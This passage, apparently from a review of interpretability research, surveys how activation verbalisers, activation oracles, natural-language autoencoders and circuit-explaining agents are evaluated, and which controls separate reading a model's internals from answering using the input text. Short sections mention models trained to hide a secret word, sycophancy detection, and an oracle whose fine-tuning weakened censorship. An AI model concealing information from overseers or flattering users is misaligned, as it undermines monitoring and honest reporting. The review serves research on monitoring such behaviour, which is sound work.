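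LIT never saw the text, so it must have found at least the name of the country in the activity. Ministral could answer most of the questions from the text, but when it verbalised Llama 3's activity, LIT scored no higher than 0.20 on any task, so knowing the answers was not enough. The control does show that a high score on these tasks is no evidence that a verbaliser found anything in the activity beyond what was in the input.

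### Rebuilding the input from the activity

Li and colleagues then tested whether the activity contains enough of the text to explain LIT's scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the activity that the text had caused. They gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that received no activity.

| Task on Llama 3 | LIT | Original text | Reconstructed text |
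|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The reconstructed text was nearly as useful as the original, so a verbaliser could do well by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. This doesn't show that LIT does so, and LIT did significantly better than both controls on the two athlete tasks. Li and colleagues say that reconstruction always did better when both methods used the same layer, but in their own figures LIT still did better on these two tasks. LIT learned to give short answers in training, which may explain why it did better.

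### When the two models know different facts

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and trained only the target on these texts. The verbaliser then received the target's activity on a prompt containing a person's name and had to give that person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. This test, PersonaQA, has three versions:

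- In the original, the attributes fit the names, so a person with a Portuguese name is likely to come from a Portuguese-speaking country.
- In the shuffled version, the attributes have no connection with the names.
- In the fantasy version, the names and the attributes are both made up.

When names were informative, LIT got the country right 72% of the time and the text-only control 36%. With shuffled attributes, the figures were 3% and 2%. When the verbaliser was given activity from a target model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned. In the fantasy version, every method scored zero on every attribute.

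The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the target's activity on a bare name may contain little information about the person. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on this activity for an easier version of the task, with at most ten possible values per attribute, and it averaged only 0.25.

Their reverse test avoids this problem. They trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the fantasy facts, so a verbaliser that reported only information in the target should have scored zero. LIT averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when both models had been trained on the facts, so training the target on them made no visible difference. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since picking one of ten values at random is right a tenth of the time, but a verbaliser that names a favourite food for someone absent from the target's training data is not describing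 the target.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles are verbalisers trained on a wider range of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the shuffled PersonaQA test in reply to an earlier version of Li and colleagues' work, because the original data were not public. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbaliser to about 14% for the fully trained oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference.

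The oracles had never seen the invented facts, so the improvement on open models is evidence that they read something from the target. They still read only a small part of what the target knew, since the trained targets answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the knowledge was fragile, because the same targets did little better than chance when the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions.

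A stricter control keeps the text the same and changes the target's state. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) applies this control to a model given maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. The paper uses 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the model wrote in both situations. An oracle that reads the model's state should sometimes respond differently to the same phrase. The tested oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

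The same study found a second problem in tests on topics that Chinese models refuse to discuss. An oracle that received no activity from the model revealed the censored facts more readily than one that received it. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the model it was explaining, so it already knew the facts, and its training had apparently loosened the censorship.

Other results were better for oracles. They scored 45% at recovering the tokens before a given position, while a language model that saw only the text at that position scored 19.5%. They also detected when researchers had pushed the target towards talking like a pirate, though the push was too weak for a reader to notice in the target's output.

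*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces AObench, a benchmark that tries to rule out answers inferred from the text alone. One of its tests gives the oracle activity from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Better training questions, activity from several layers and other changes raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance.

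They also argue that earlier tests underrated oracles. Their example is a test for sycophancy, in which the oracle must tell whether the model is going along with the user. The original oracle tended to answer "no", so its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and it scored 0.83 on a measure that uses those probabilities. This can't fully explain the earlier poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same kind of measure on their own sycophancy test and got at most 0.60.

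On another task, predicting why a model is about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activity from 50 tokens, beating an ordinary copy of the model that read the full text. But the oracle had extra training, partly on questions about a model's instructions, and the copy had none. A fairer comparison would use a model with the oracle's training that receives the text instead of the activity. Bauer and colleagues ran this control once, early in the project. They mention in a footnote that the control performed similarly to the oracle, but they were too unsure of the result to treat it as strong evidence. They write that if the result held on every task, oracles would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, but would be no better than reading the text for monitoring a model.

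### Natural-language autoencoders

An oracle can take hints from the question it is asked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural-language autoencoders, which need no question. A verbaliser model describes a target model's activation in a few short paragraphs, and a third model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbaliser and reconstructor train together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variance.

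A description can raise this reconstruction score by quoting the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's lower layers, so quoting the last few words of the input can put it in nearly the same state as the target. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, captured 64% of the variance. The autoencoder it was compared with captured about 80%, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Descriptions from the standard design copied only 2.8, and the paper does not treat copying as a major problem at present.

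Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

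Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five of their main accuracy tests. They use these tests to compare stages of training, which is sounder because every stage has the same opportunity to benefit from the text. For stronger evidence, they edited the descriptions. When Claude was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's activity. The line then ended in a mouse-related rhyme about half the time. Reading the text can't produce this effect, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the added difference carries the content of the edit. The model may therefore be responding to new information, as it would to a changed prompt, so the result doesn't establish whether the original description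 was right about its plans.

Models trained to hide a secret word offer another check, because the word does not appear in what they write. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers trained on ordinary models to twelve copies trained to hide a word, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. Such a hit rate should be reported with a false-positive rate. In a similar test, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions of one model's copies mentioned "book" 40% of the time when the secret was something else. A verbaliser that does this would appear to do very well on the copy whose secret word is "book".

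### Agents that explain circuits

Some explanations describe the parts of a model instead of a single activation. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. Most are attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In the best-known example, GPT-2 must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have published accounts of which heads do this and what each contributes.

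In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. The agent ran experiments on each component, averaging 14.2 tool calls, and wrote an explanation of the component's role. Another language model then matched each explanation to one of the roles that human researchers had published for that circuit. The agent looked competitive with the humans, but so did a simpler system in which Claude read one fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

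The test had several weaknesses. When asked directly, Claude could list from memory the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles. For another circuit, it guessed a mechanism close to the published one without running anything. The matching also made guessing easier because one circuit has only two published roles, so a random choice would be right half the time.

Some published answers were doubtful too. One study had labelled a head in the Pythia model a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that described this head more accurately than the original paper would have lost marks.

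Researchers mixed scrambled numbers into the agent's experimental results to test how much it relied on memory. Accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory alone does not explain the scores. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still see the pattern or because it was filling in what it remembered. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

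### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues propose a metric that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. They swap separately the weights that determine where a head attends ($KQ$) and those that determine what it writes ($OV$). The distance between two heads is

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\big(D_{KQ}+D_{OV}\big)$$

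where each $D$ measures how far a swap shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. They then score how well the agent has sorted the heads into groups. If a head's average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. This is close to 1 for a head that clearly belongs where it is and negative for one that fits better elsewhere.

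| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Claude without experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | **0.21** | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | **0.10** | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | **0.16** | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | **0.02** | 0.01 | **0.02** |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | **0.17** | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups usually scored best. This is independent support for them, because the metric doesn't use the researchers' labels. The two automated systems looked weaker on this metric than they did when a judge compared their explanations with published ones.

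The metric scores only the grouping, so a completely wrong description would not lower the score of a perfect group. It also does not detect memorisation, since a model that recalled the published groups would receive the same score as those groups. Two heads may seem interchangeable simply because neither matters much. Haklay and colleagues present the metric as a proof of concept, and it covers attention heads only.

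### Circuits compiled from programs

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoid published circuits by starting from short programs. A compiler turns each program into a small transformer, and further training makes its weights more like an ordinary model's while keeping each step of the program in a known component. One program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the resulting network, one component marks each "x" and another averages the marks. The benchmark has 84 such circuits with 163 labelled components.

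An agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It must sort each component into one of five types, describe the component's role and say what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues tested their agent with four language models:

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of component | 0.74 | **0.79** | 0.76 | 0.67 |
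| Description of its role | 0.46 | 0.58 | **0.59** | 0.25 |
| What the circuit does | 0.63 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.25 |

An agent is unlikely to have memorised the answers for the compiled programs, but it may still be able to guess them. Of the 163 components, 72 are of one type, so always naming that type would score 0.44. The score in the last row is the easiest to reach without looking inside the network, because the examples show what the circuit does. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. In 12 it observed the network without intervening on it, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. It still described what the circuits do as well as their own agent did. Testing an agent that sees only the examples would show how much of each score depends on access to the network. The study's ablations remove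 one stage of the investigation at a time and do not include this test.

Rankings on small compiled circuits may not carry over to ordinary models. Gemini wrote the best descriptions of the compiled circuits. But on a ten-component circuit that Llama 3 uses to add three numbers, human judges rated only one of Gemini's descriptions fully correct, compared with eight of Claude's and six of GPT-5.4's. Gemini's main mistake was to treat components whose activity resembled the answer as causes of it. Ten components are too few to establish a new ranking.

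### Explanations that repeat the whole question

Language models can also explain their own answers. A common test of these explanations inserts a word into the question and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the word, so an explanation that repeats the entire question always passes.

Suppose researchers insert one word into each of ten questions and the answer changes in three. The original test looks only at those three. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) instead rewards a model in every case where influence and mention agree, including when an irrelevant word goes unmentioned:

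| What the explanations mention | Original test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Every inserted word | 3 of 3 | 3 of 10 |
| Only the words that changed the answer | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 |
| None of the inserted words | 0 of 3 | 7 of 10 |

Counting agreement removes the reward for repetition, but when few words matter, a model that mentions none of them can still score well. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) describes a correlational version of the test that avoids both problems. It correlates how much each word shifts the prediction with whether the explanation mentions it, so a model that always or never mentions the word cannot score well.

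Simulation tests measure how well an explanation helps others predict a model's answers, instead of counting mentions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Such a gain shows self-knowledge only if another model's explanations of the same answers help less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models, but how much they helped depended on who made the predictions and how the researchers had altered the questions.
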